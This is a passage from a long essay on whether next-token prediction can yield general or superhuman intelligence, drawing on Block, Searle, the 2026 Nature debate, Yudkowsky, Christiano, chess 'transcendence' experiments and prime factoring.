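Shieber then imagined the largest store he could, a universe filled with memory at one bit per Planck volume, a cube whose sides are about 10⁻³⁵ metres long. That gives an N of about 10¹⁸⁴, and the table runs out after 37 seconds of conversation, or roughly 120 words. A universe ten times as old would add only 0.6 seconds. The machine also needs time to fetch its answers, since no signal travels faster than light, and this lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

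A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By the same formula, a table of that size would cover about nine words of conversation, so a model that can talk sensibly for an hour cannot be doing it with a stored list of whole conversations.

Block had anticipated the objection about size. He was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and one counterexample is enough to refute such a claim, even a physically impossible one. Some defenders of the test redefine intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that they have conceded his main point, because the new definition includes a condition on what happens inside the machine.

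Block and Shieber are both right, but about different claims. Block shows that behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence, while Shieber shows that in the physical world a long enough conversation rules out the one mechanism Block proved unintelligent. Shieber adds that this does not prove the test sufficient, since another argument against it might succeed. It is therefore an open question whether a machine of feasible size could behave intelligently in every situation and still lack intelligence.

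Block did suggest some smaller candidates, such as a robot with a complete theory of your psychology, which calculates what you would say and says it. A text predictor could conceivably work the same way, by modelling the writer. Block thought that such a robot might only be manipulating descriptions of your thinking, without doing any thinking of its own. It is far less obvious that the robot doesn't think than that the table doesn't, since the robot would have to follow your reasoning step by step to reach your conclusions. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that his claim about the robot went too far.

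The table is also limited because someone has to write its entries. It could contain the proof of an unsolved conjecture only if its makers had already found the proof or been extraordinarily lucky. When Jones plays good chess, each move comes from a grandmaster. But if a model produces a correct proof that no human has written, there may be nobody whose intelligence it is relaying.

### The Chinese room

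John Searle's 1980 argument is broader than Block's. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in Chinese characters. The person follows the rules, which refer only to the characters' shapes, and sends back replies that read like a native speaker's. The person does everything a computer running the rulebook as a program would do, but still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* traces the argument to the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax (rules for arranging symbols) does not suffice for semantics (what the symbols mean).

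According to the systems reply, the person is only one component of a system that also includes the rules and notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the person memorised the rules and did all the work mentally, they would be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese.

The computer scientist Levesque uses a simpler room to argue that this answer fails. A person who cannot add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sum. A book that gave the sum for every possible list would let the person do this without knowing how to add, but it would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. A book short enough to memorise would have to contain a method of adding, and anyone who memorised that method and could carry it out would know how to add.

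Levesque's example is evidence against the claim that memorised rules can never amount to a mental ability. It is less effective against Searle's claim about meaning, because a person can add correctly without knowing what the numbers count, whereas understanding Chinese includes knowing what the words refer to. If Searle's argument is sound, no computer program understands anything, so it applies no more to predictors than to other software. Most functional definitions of AGI do not require understanding in his sense.

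### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

The argument was about imaginary machines until February 2026, when Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that real ones already have it. They started from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it accounts for the evidence better than its rivals do. We conclude that other people are intelligent because intelligence best explains how they converse, solve problems and cope with new subjects, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand. Chen and colleagues argue that language models now behave in the same way over a comparable range of subjects, so by the same standard the models are intelligent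 too.

According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which they do not demand of a machine because very few humans make any. They judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. They also say that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a human-like design.

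Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a classic experiment, researchers trained pigeons to tell photographs that included people from photographs that didn't. The birds went on to sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody infers from this that they could reason flexibly about people.

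Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a study of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdicts but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models tended to answer confidently, even when they were told the evidence was uncertain.

These examples show that agreement on one measure can hide important differences, but the differences the critics describe are themselves differences in behaviour. The models expressed too much confidence, which anyone could see without examining their internals, and the pigeons would fail almost any further test of reasoning. The examples therefore support using wider and harder tests, which Chen and colleagues could accept without giving up their method. To show that no amount of behaviour could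 ever be enough, the critics would need a case in which the behaviour matched everywhere and intelligence was still absent, such as Block's table, which nobody can build.

The reply also made factual claims about early-2026 models, including that they struggled with long chains of reasoning and that their solutions to open mathematical problems mostly recombined existing techniques. AI systems have since proved much harder results, so those claims need fresh evidence, whether or not the argument about behaviour is right.

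### Does "it predicts tokens" explain a proof?

Another reply, from Vannacci (2026) in *AI and the human mind*, is that Chen and colleagues treat both the human mind and language models as black boxes when only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces behaviour, so intelligence is the best available explanation. But people designed and built language models, and know that they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. In Vannacci's view, this is enough to explain the models' behaviour without appealing to intelligence.

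Saying that a model predicts tokens does not explain why it succeeds at a task. Suppose a model writes a correct proof of a theorem that appears nowhere in its training text. It predicted tokens, but it would also have done so if the proof had contained a fatal error, and so does a small model that writes nonsense. An explanation of its success has to show why it gave a high probability to a step that works and low probabilities to the many wrong steps that read just as well.

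We know from the training objective what standard training used to select the network's computations, but not what those computations are. When the network produces a proof, it might be recalling a similar one, combining familiar steps, or carrying out a procedure that keeps track of which statements follow from which. All three are compatible with the objective, but whether the model reasoned depends on which of them occurred.

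Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, replies to this kind of point that a complex system need not be mysterious. We know a language model's architecture and objective, he argues, even though the steps behind a particular output may be hard to trace. He is right that nothing about a model is hidden in principle, since its developers can inspect every number in it, but this means only that they could find an explanation, not that they have one. Leon Bergen, a co-author of the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

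Vannacci's standard of proof is also too demanding. He asks for evidence that a machine's known mechanism cannot fully explain its behaviour before we call it generally intelligent. But the mechanism of any physical system, described in enough detail, explains everything the system does. A complete neuroscience would explain every proof mathematicians have written in terms of cells and chemicals, and we would not conclude that mathematicians had never been intelligent. Vannacci can reply that humans are exempt because our concept of intelligence comes from them, but that gives no reason why a full explanation should count against the intelligence of anything else.

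His objection is stronger when it is specifically about memorisation. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that critics often move from the simplicity of the training objective to the claim that models have memorised patterns in their training data. Memorisation, unlike "token prediction", is an alternative to reasoning as an explanation of a correct answer. Researchers can test for it by searching for the answer in earlier publications, changing the problem so that the remembered answer would be wrong, or writing a new problem. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* pointed to a paper which noted that several AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős had looked new until people found them in the literature. The earlier publications weaken those solutions as evidence of discovery, though they don't prove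 that the models copied them.

Researchers can also choose between the explanations by looking inside the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tests of what a model does, studies of what information it contains, and interventions that show which information it uses. The survey rates interventions as the strongest evidence for claims about machine thinking, and the scarcest.

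### Where the behaviour came from

The philosopher Tim Maudlin has a simpler objection to judging people and machines by behaviour alone. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he argues that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, including how the behaviour came about. If a person answers hard questions, it matters whether they had a phone. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully after learning that many people are making imitation fruit. Maudlin thinks it is fair to treat a computer differently from a person who gives the same answers, because we know that a large team of engineers built the computer to produce such answers.

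Probability theory supports him. Let I be the hypothesis that a system is intelligent and B its observed behaviour. Bayes' rule says that

P(I | B) / P(not I | B) = [P(I) / P(not I)] × [P(B | I) / P(B | not I)].

The last fraction is the probability of the behaviour if the system is intelligent, divided by its probability if the system isn't. Knowing where a system came from can change this ratio. Suppose the odds that the system is intelligent start out even, and an intelligent system would certainly solve the problem. If the solution is on the web, an unintelligent model trained on the web might still reproduce it half the time, so a correct answer raises the odds only to 2 to 1. The same answer would be much stronger evidence of intelligence if it came from a student who had never seen the solution and couldn't look it up.

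But the formula also shows how a machine can overcome the suspicion. If an unintelligent system would solve a newly written problem only one time in a hundred, success raises the odds to 100 to 1. These numbers are invented, and the dispute is over what they should be. Still, knowing that a model learned from human text gives us a reason to choose tests on which that text would give little direct help, but it doesn't justify ignoring the results.

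Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to build a system to produce the signs of thought and then accept those signs as evidence of thought. This is a good reason to distrust fluent and sympathetic conversation, which developers train for directly. His objection is weaker where the output has to work. Salvaggio himself says that code runs or doesn't run, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same is true of proofs, because a proof that only looks valid will fail when someone checks it.

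Maudlin also makes a much stronger claim. In reply to another commenter, he said that outputs alone could never persuade him that a system was intelligent, because of the lookup table. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be larger than the universe. But we can confidently call the table unintelligent because we know everything it does. Nobody knows that much about a large language model, so its modest size cannot show that feasible machines can produce such outputs without intelligence unless we have already decided that the model has none.

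### Mechanism as definition and mechanism as evidence

People who say that mechanism matters may mean that a certain mechanism is part of what intelligence is, or that knowing a system's mechanism helps us predict how it will behave in untested cases. Maudlin's comments contain both ideas, and it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing.

Experiments on walking robots show how knowing a system's mechanism can help predict its behaviour. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe a comparison between controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which read the robot's sensors, and simple oscillators, which repeat a fixed rhythm and ignore the sensors. Both scored well on standard tests, but when the researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers got much worse and the oscillators performed as before. The test scores did not reveal this difference,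 but someone who knew how the controllers worked could have predicted it. The simpler mechanism was more robust, so simplicity alone does not show that a mechanism will fail.

The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, argues from how language models are trained. Judges' written opinions often leave out considerations that influenced them, such as their political preferences or views on economic policy. A model that learns from the opinions has no access to those reasons. Leiter says this is why models decide cases more like law students than like judges. His argument implies a specific failure that people can check for. Other contributors replied that the failure would show ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, and that developers now train models in ways that go beyond imitating published text.

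Claims about definition are harder to check. Searle requires something like the causal powers of a brain. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) includes a set of structural requirements in its definition of general intelligence, and argues that higher benchmark scores are no evidence that a system has met them, because the available benchmarks do not test for the full set. Block requires only a minimum of "richness" in the processing, and admits that he cannot say exactly what that is. A person who prefers a functional definition can reject all these conditions and say that even the impossible table would be AGI, because it would answer every question as well as an expert, and a vaccine made to its instructions would work. Block would not dispute that it could do these things, but he uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, and would still say that the table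 has none.

The two roles of mechanism lead to different conclusions about a "sufficiently capable" predictor. If the phrase means that the predictor would succeed at every task that a definition of AGI covers, we don't need its mechanism as evidence of how it would perform on them. An objector has to argue that intelligence requires some further mechanism that a predictor could not contain. Block's minimum would not exclude a bounded predictor, because no such system is large enough to be his table. We cannot assume that today's models would succeed at every task. Most of the situations they will meet are untested, and how developers trained them is good evidence of where they are likely to fail.

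## Does learning to predict human text cap a system at human ability?

Many people expect human training text to limit language models. A pure predictor learns only to match what people have written, so it seems unable to become smarter than the smartest of them. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* had heard skilled Google engineers say that even enormous neural networks must stop at human level, because the intelligence on the internet is human.

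A predictor limited to human ability could still meet most definitions of AGI, but not the one in OpenAI's Charter, which requires systems that outperform humans. It also could never solve a problem that no human had been able to solve.

The answer also depends on what "human ability" means. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes doing better overall than any one person from doing better on each question than the person who is best at it. People tend to write about what they know, so a good predictor will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. No single person can do both, so the predictor does better overall than any one person, but neither specialist would learn anything from its answers in their own field. It is much less obvious that a predictor could outdo specialists in their own fields.

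### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In April 2023, Yudkowsky argued that a predictor may need more intelligence than the writer whose words it predicts. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but a predictor that has read only the introduction and methods has to work out the result in advance. Similarly, it has to forecast the winner of an election that a reporter wrote about after learning who won. Yudkowsky's other examples include lists of large numbers with their prime factors, which a writer can easily produce by starting from the factors.

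Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a medical example in "Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?", a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A hospital report describes a patient with sudden confusion and tremors and continues, "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The doctor only has to copy the laboratory result, while the model has to predict it. Suppose the model gives "elevated" a probability of 0.7 and "normal" 0.2, and the next word is "normal". Its loss is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.5 bits if the word had been "elevated". Training then slightly strengthens whatever in the network favoured "normal". Over many reports, a network that captures how illnesses affect ammonia will have a lower loss than one that has only learned which medical words tend to occur together.

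In that example, a model could learn the relevant medicine from textbooks. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a July 2026 essay, describes a version in which nobody understands the disease. Bat farmers arrive with a cough and later develop a fever, and their doctors record this. A predictor could start by guessing "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To become more accurate, it would eventually need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors has.

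The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars in the late 1500s without discovering the laws that govern them. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a model trained to predict each entry in his journal. The better the model captured how planets move, the better it would predict the entries, even though Brahe could not have explained the pattern. They acknowledge that real networks trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A developer has tried something similar with physics, using a model trained on text written before 1900. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how the model reasons about observations that the physics of that time could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect. But the developer also used reinforcement learning, so any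 success would not show what prediction alone can do.

In all these cases, the next word depends on a fact about the world that the writer observed but may not have understood. Yudkowsky quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

Yudkowsky extends the argument to text that comes entirely from someone's head. A predictor has to anticipate which mistakes the writer will make. He compares the predictor to an actress who knows you well enough to play you convincingly, including your errors. The mistakes in her performance don't mean that she is as error-prone as you are. Predictors also have less time than writers. A person may spend an hour on the lyrics for a rap battle, but the network must predict each token in one pass through its layers.

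These examples show that predicting text can require more intelligence than its writers had. But greater intelligence may not always help, since some of what comes next may be as unpredictable as a coin toss.

### How much the difficulty of the task tells us

Yudkowsky concluded that predicting text, the task these models are trained on, is harder than being a human. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that this compares perfect performance at one task with ordinary performance at the other. Human brains also work partly by predicting sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard as predicting all text, because people can observe the results of any experiment. For example, a friend of Kulveit's analysed the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, and predicting what he saw on his screen would have required modelling a vast number of particle collisions.

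Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, similarly wrote that achieving perfect loss on GPT-4's task is obviously much harder than being human, but that achieving the loss GPT-4 actually reached is probably much easier than matching humans at what humans do. Yudkowsky replied to Kulveit that he had only meant to refute the idea that training on human text cannot produce abilities that humans lack. Kulveit had already accepted that it can.

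Kulveit's more damaging criticism concerns bounded predictors. Training puts a network's limited capacity where it lowers the loss most for the capacity used. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and an immensely capable mind that has read the person's social media history gives "mongo" a 20% probability in advance. Kulveit thinks no imaginable bounded system would devote much effort to this. He adds that some people try to predict lottery numbers, but the difficulty of that task is no evidence of how clever they are.

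The same reasoning weakens the example of the actress. Kulveit divides people's errors into random ones, which a bounded predictor can rarely anticipate, and systematic ones, which it can often predict most simply by running the same faulty process. If a pupil always forgets to carry the one, a network could predict the pupil's answers by adding without carrying, and would not need to compute the right ones. A perfect predictor would have to be much more capable than the people it predicts, but a real one may achieve most of the possible improvement in prediction by working somewhat as they do.

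### Asking for someone wiser than any real person

In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance. Sutskever suggested asking a good enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but he argued that a network that predicts ordinary people well must have learned how their thoughts, feelings and ideas produce what they do. He thought it could then work out, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree", how someone with far greater mental ability would behave.

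Critics reply that a pure predictor's target is existing text, so an accurate prediction can be a wrong answer. Even if a network could produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease, a perfect predictor given the prompt "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is" would assign that cure almost no probability. The people who write those words are mostly journalists explaining that there isn't a cure yet, relatives hoping for one, and sellers of supplements. Almost none of them go on to describe a cure that works.

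Better prediction could even make the problem worse. Children learning English often say "goed" because they apply a rule too widely, and they stop when they learn the exceptions. An imperfect predictor that has learned to give correct answers might similarly give them to questions no one can answer yet, and stop doing so as it came to match human text more closely.

The same reply applies to Sutskever's wise person. Ordinary people wrote every passage that claims to give the advice of someone wiser than anyone alive, so a perfect predictor of those passages would reproduce ordinary people's idea of great wisdom. Sutskever relies on the network to go beyond this, but no text by anyone that wise exists, so training on text can't reward the right extrapolation or penalize a wrong one.

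An obvious remedy is to write a prompt that looks like a page from a medical textbook published in 2050. To see why this may not help, let s stand for the kind of source that the text came from. The predictor's probability for a continuation is then

P(continuation | prompt) = Σₛ P(s | prompt) × P(continuation | prompt, s).

The training text contains no genuine textbook from 2050, so a predictor that matched that text perfectly would assign zero probability to a prompt coming from one. A prompt that looked like such a textbook could then only come from science fiction, a hoax, or people discussing how to prompt language models. Realistic details such as references and publication data would only suggest a more careful forgery.

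Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a language model on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model's output describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels, and treats a second world war as doubtful. This is weak evidence about what prediction can achieve, since the model is small and no one in 1930 could have forecast much of the following century. But it illustrates that putting a future date in a prompt adds no information from that date.

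Training a model on examples of good answers only partly solves the problem. The model learns to predict careful answers to questions, but people wrote those answers too, and a careful person asked for an undiscovered cure will say that nobody has found one. Reinforcement learning can reward an answer that works, whether or not a person would have written it.

The critics' argument is strongest when the next words depend on what people believe. It is much weaker for the hospital report or Brahe's journal, where the next words depend on the patient's blood or the position of Mars. A perfect predictor would therefore surpass human understanding when forecasting observations, but it would still repeat human opinions when asked for them.

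### What observation leaves undecided

Even texts that record facts may leave the causes uncertain. Suppose doctors give some patients a drug, and their notes show that 30% of the treated patients die, compared with 10% of the untreated ones. The drug may raise everyone's risk of death from 10% to 30%. Or the doctors may have given it only to the sickest patients, half of whom would have died without it, in which case it saves many lives. If the notes don't record how ill the patients were beforehand, both explanations fit them equally well.

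A predictor could forecast those notes as accurately as possible without knowing which explanation is right. Neither more notes of the same kind nor more computation would help. AGI Friday suggests that a model with a theory of the new disease could predict which medicine will help, but this does not follow from its ability to predict the case notes. To settle the matter, someone would have to give the drug to patients chosen at random.

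Human text includes the results of many such experiments, and a predictor can learn from them all, so this limit is not any particular writer's ability. A predictor may also find explanations that people have missed in published data. But it cannot choose the next experiment while learning from a fixed body of text. If existing observations fit several explanations, an ideal predictor would divide its probability among them.

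### Thinking in order to predict, or copying the steps

Christiano distinguished two ways a model might think well, and the distinction matters more for real models than for ideal ones. A model might do its best thinking *in order to* predict what a person will say, as the actress does. Or it might think well only *by* predicting what a person would say, because it has learned to produce sequences of useful steps like those people have written down. The copied steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they did when people took them.

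Christiano proposed a test of how much a model's ability depends on imitating human thought. The model first predicts the outcome of a news story directly, then predicts what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the written reasoning gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from imitation. Christiano expected the direct guesses to benefit from the great deal of unspoken knowledge a model picks up about how news stories turn out, but he thought that copying human reasoning would be more useful for most economically valuable work.

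If much of a model's ability comes from copied reasoning, human methods loosely limit that ability. The model can combine steps that different people invented and apply them to problems that nobody has had time for, but it would lack any kind of step that no human has taken. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect a machine to surpass its teachers partly by using the same general skills faster and with fewer mistakes. According to Christiano, a model close to perfect prediction would have almost no need to copy human reasoning, but he expected AI to transform the world well before any model came that close.

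### Chess without the best players

Chess is a clear test because players have numerical ratings and computers play far better than any human. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, titotal imagined an advanced model trained on every human chess game, excluding any played by computers. To predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the world's best player, the model would need a brilliant understanding of chess. But it would then play like Carlsen and lose badly to the chess program Stockfish.

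Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If the training games named the winner first, he argued, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level when a user began the text with a statement that White wins. Bayes' rule shows what such a heading would do. For a given position,

P(move | White wins) = P(move) × P(White wins | move) / P(White wins).

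The heading makes each move more or less likely according to how often White wins after it. Suppose that White has three possible moves:

| Move | How often people play it | How often White then wins | Probability once the text says White wins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solid | 60% | 50% | 77% |
| Brilliant | 1% | 95% | 2.5% |
| Blunder | 39% | 20% | 20% |

The blunder becomes half as likely and the solid move more likely, so the model would play better than the people in its data. But it would still hardly ever play the brilliant move, because a win is only weak evidence that White found it. The heading also makes Black's mistakes more likely, and a real opponent might not make them. A heading describing White as having beaten the best computer a thousand times in a row would imply much stronger play, but no human game fits that description, so it would have the same problem as the textbook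 from 2050. Naming the winner can therefore make the model better than the players in its data, but does not guarantee superhuman chess. Titotal responded that the model would still be matching patterns in human games.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a predictor could play better chess than the people whose games it was trained on. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the text of human games from the website Lichess one character at a time. The training games were limited to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. The models were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and the result came at the end of each game's text. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three of its weaker settings. A model lost if it failed to produce a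 legal move in five attempts.

The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The first model's rating was nearly 500 above that of the best players in its data, a gap at which the stronger side is expected to score more than 90% of the available points. The third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating.

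### Why sampling mattered

The two successful models outperformed the players they learned from only when the researchers changed how the models chose moves. They did this by adjusting the temperature, written τ, a setting that language models usually have. The sampling routine raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 1, it uses the model's original probabilities. As τ approaches zero, it almost always picks the most probable token. Zhang and colleagues got their best results at τ = 0.001.

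They also proved that some change of this kind was necessary in a simplified setting. Suppose that k experts all face the same questions, and each contributes equally to the training data. A perfect predictor gives every answer the average of the experts' probabilities, so if people draw answers directly from it, its expected score R is the average of theirs:

R(predictor) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the best expert's score.

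In this setting, an imitator provably cannot beat the people it imitates, but the proof does not apply when the model samples at low temperature, which turns the average of their choices into a majority vote. If players find the best move in a position 40% of the time and divide the rest equally among six bad moves, each bad move has a probability of 10%. A model that samples at τ = 1 plays the best move 40% of the time. At τ = 0.5 this rises to 73%, and near zero it is almost 100%.

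The vote helps only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, a model at low temperature will make it every time. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why their third model failed. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in this way. Players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose, which fits their explanation. However, the comparison covers only three sets of games and excludes most middlegame positions, which occurred too rarely to measure.

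Low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only about two percentage points per move. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, probably ones where a blunder could decide the game. The models became stronger by avoiding mistakes that many of the players they learned from would also have avoided. Zhang and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond the ability of a human expert.

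### Combining what different people know

Some of the same researchers later looked for other ways a model could exceed the sources of its data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues invented a world of people, places and facts, and created simulated experts who each knew part of it. They trained language models on paragraphs these experts wrote, then tested the models on the facts. With 100 experts who were each right on only 20% of the facts and made independent errors on the rest, a model answered over 80% correctly at low temperature. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the experts.

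Majority voting fails when most people share a misconception, but a predictor can still do well if people who understand a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an equal mixture of questions, each scores 60%. If each expert writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a perfect predictor of that text scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%, even at a temperature of 1. This does not contradict the theorem, because the experts no longer contribute equally to every subject. In the simulations, models reached almost perfect accuracy with enough such experts, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

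Neither of these methods produces an answer that no expert knew. To test for that, Abreu and colleagues used questions that required two facts from different experts. For example, one expert might know which country a person was born in and another might know that country's capital, but no expert could name the capital of the person's birthplace. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on how often answers appeared. When it could write down the intermediate fact first, it answered over 60% correctly.

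A predictor can therefore give a correct answer that none of its sources knew, at least when the answer is a short combination of things they did know. This is still far from inventing a new concept or method. Abreu and colleagues did not test that ability, which they call "skill discovery", and their framework does not cover it.

### What a predictor knows and what it will say

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the knowledge a predictor contains from the text it produces. We can say a predictor contains knowledge if a person could recover it from the predictor's probabilities or internal workings. The text it produces depends on which continuation is likely after a particular prompt. Perfect prediction does not generally limit the knowledge to human level, but it does make the predictor reproduce many human limits in its answers. Williamson says a model before post-training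 is as likely to lie or write gibberish as the part of the internet it learned from.

Cunningham shows how much a prompt's wording can matter. A model might learn the cycles of the planets from astronomers' records, even if the astronomers never noticed them. If asked where Venus will be on June 16, it should predict an astronomer's answer, including the astronomer's mistakes. But if the prompt is "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should predict the real position. The model has the same knowledge in both cases, but only the second prompt makes the truth the most likely continuation. A question about the character of people born under Virgo is likely to get a false answer, because believers in astrology write most of the text on that subject.

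Comparing two of a model's predictions can sometimes reveal information that its usual output doesn't show. In the chess example, adding to the text that White wins raised the probability of the brilliant move from 1% to 2.5%, while the solid move became only 1.3 times as likely. A player who chose the move with the largest proportional increase would choose the brilliant one, although the model itself would almost never play it. This method needs the same caution as the doctors' notes about the drug. The players who find the brilliant move may be stronger, and they may win because of how they play afterwards.

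In other cases, recovering the knowledge could take an enormous amount of work. If a correct answer has probability p after a prompt, a person who samples repeatedly will need 1/p attempts on average. An answer with a log loss of 40 bits would take about a trillion attempts, and the person would also have to recognise it. A more specific prompt could make the answer more likely, but only by supplying some of the missing information. In the worst case, a person would have to almost work out the answer before they could write the right prompt.

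## Could a predictor crack a cryptographic key or settle an open problem?

Yudkowsky's simplest example of superhuman prediction, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, is a list of numbers that he says probably exists somewhere on the internet. Each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the two primes. Anyone can write such a line by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but a predictor that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes.

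Finding the prime factors of large products would break RSA, a widely used encryption system. An RSA user publishes the product of two large primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can read messages meant for that user. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, recovering them would take trillions of years on standard computers, although a quantum computer could do it fairly easily. The RSA numbers that engineers factored with the help of AI agents in 2026 were less than half as long as the 2,048-bit numbers in common use. Yudkowsky wanted his list to show that predicting a line can take far more ability than writing it, and he did not expect a GPT model to complete the list for large primes.

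### The loss on one line

Suppose a line of text gives a 2,048-bit product of two random 1,024-bit primes, followed by the primes themselves. About one in 710 numbers of 1,024 bits is prime, which leaves roughly 2¹⁰¹³ candidates for the first prime. A predictor that cannot factor the product has to spread its probability over nearly all of them, so its loss on the first prime is about 1,000 bits. Its loss on the second prime is almost zero, because it can divide the product by the first. An ideal predictor has almost no loss on either prime, because the product determines both.

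If the primes come first, no factoring is needed. The writer chose them at random, so nobody can predict them, and the product then follows by multiplication. The approximate losses in bits are:

| Order | Part of the line | Ideal predictor | Predictor that cannot factor |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Product first | Product | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| | First prime | 0 | 1,000 |
| | Second prime | 0 | 0 |
| | **Total** | **2,000** | **3,000** |
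| Primes first | First prime | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| | Second prime | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| | Product | 0 | 0 |
| | **Total** | **2,000** | **2,000** |

By the product rule of probability, the ideal predictor's total is the same in both orders. The other predictor can multiply numbers but not factor them, so its total changes with the order.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for predictors that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. The proof assumes that one-way permutations exist. These are functions that shuffle the possible inputs in a way that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If a text gives a random input to such a function and the resulting output, the best polynomial-time predictor has a higher total loss when the output comes first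 than when the input does.

They saw the same pattern when they trained transformers on rule 30, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells. Researchers believe the rule is hard to reverse. The networks predicted the row eight steps after a starting row as well as any predictor could, but they never reached the lowest possible loss when predicting the starting row from the later one.

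### An experiment with small primes

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained networks on text very similar to Yudkowsky's list. Each line gave two primes below 100,000 and their product. One network, with about 400 million parameters, read the primes first. An identical network read every line backwards, so it saw the product first and then the larger prime. Converted to bits, their losses were:

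| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Primes first, lowest possible | 13.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 25 |
| Primes first, trained network | 13.0 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 32 |
| Product first, lowest possible | 0 | 0 | 25.4 | 25 |
| Product first, trained network | 0.03 | 12.1 | 31.1 | 43 |

The network given the product first extracted less than one bit of information from it about the larger prime. But its tiny loss on the smaller prime shows that it learned division almost perfectly. The other network learned to multiply, though imperfectly.

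These products have at most ten digits, and an ordinary program could factor any of them instantly by trying the 9,592 primes below 100,000. The mathematical difficulty that protects RSA therefore cannot explain the failure. A lack of training pressure cannot explain it either, since every line in the training data was a factoring problem. The researchers put a separator of seven fixed tokens between the product and the primes to make hard operations easier to learn. But the network could not write intermediate steps there, and its training data contained no examples of how to factor. Papadopoulos and colleagues expected larger networks to learn multiplication eventually but still find factoring very hard.

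### How little the training loss would change

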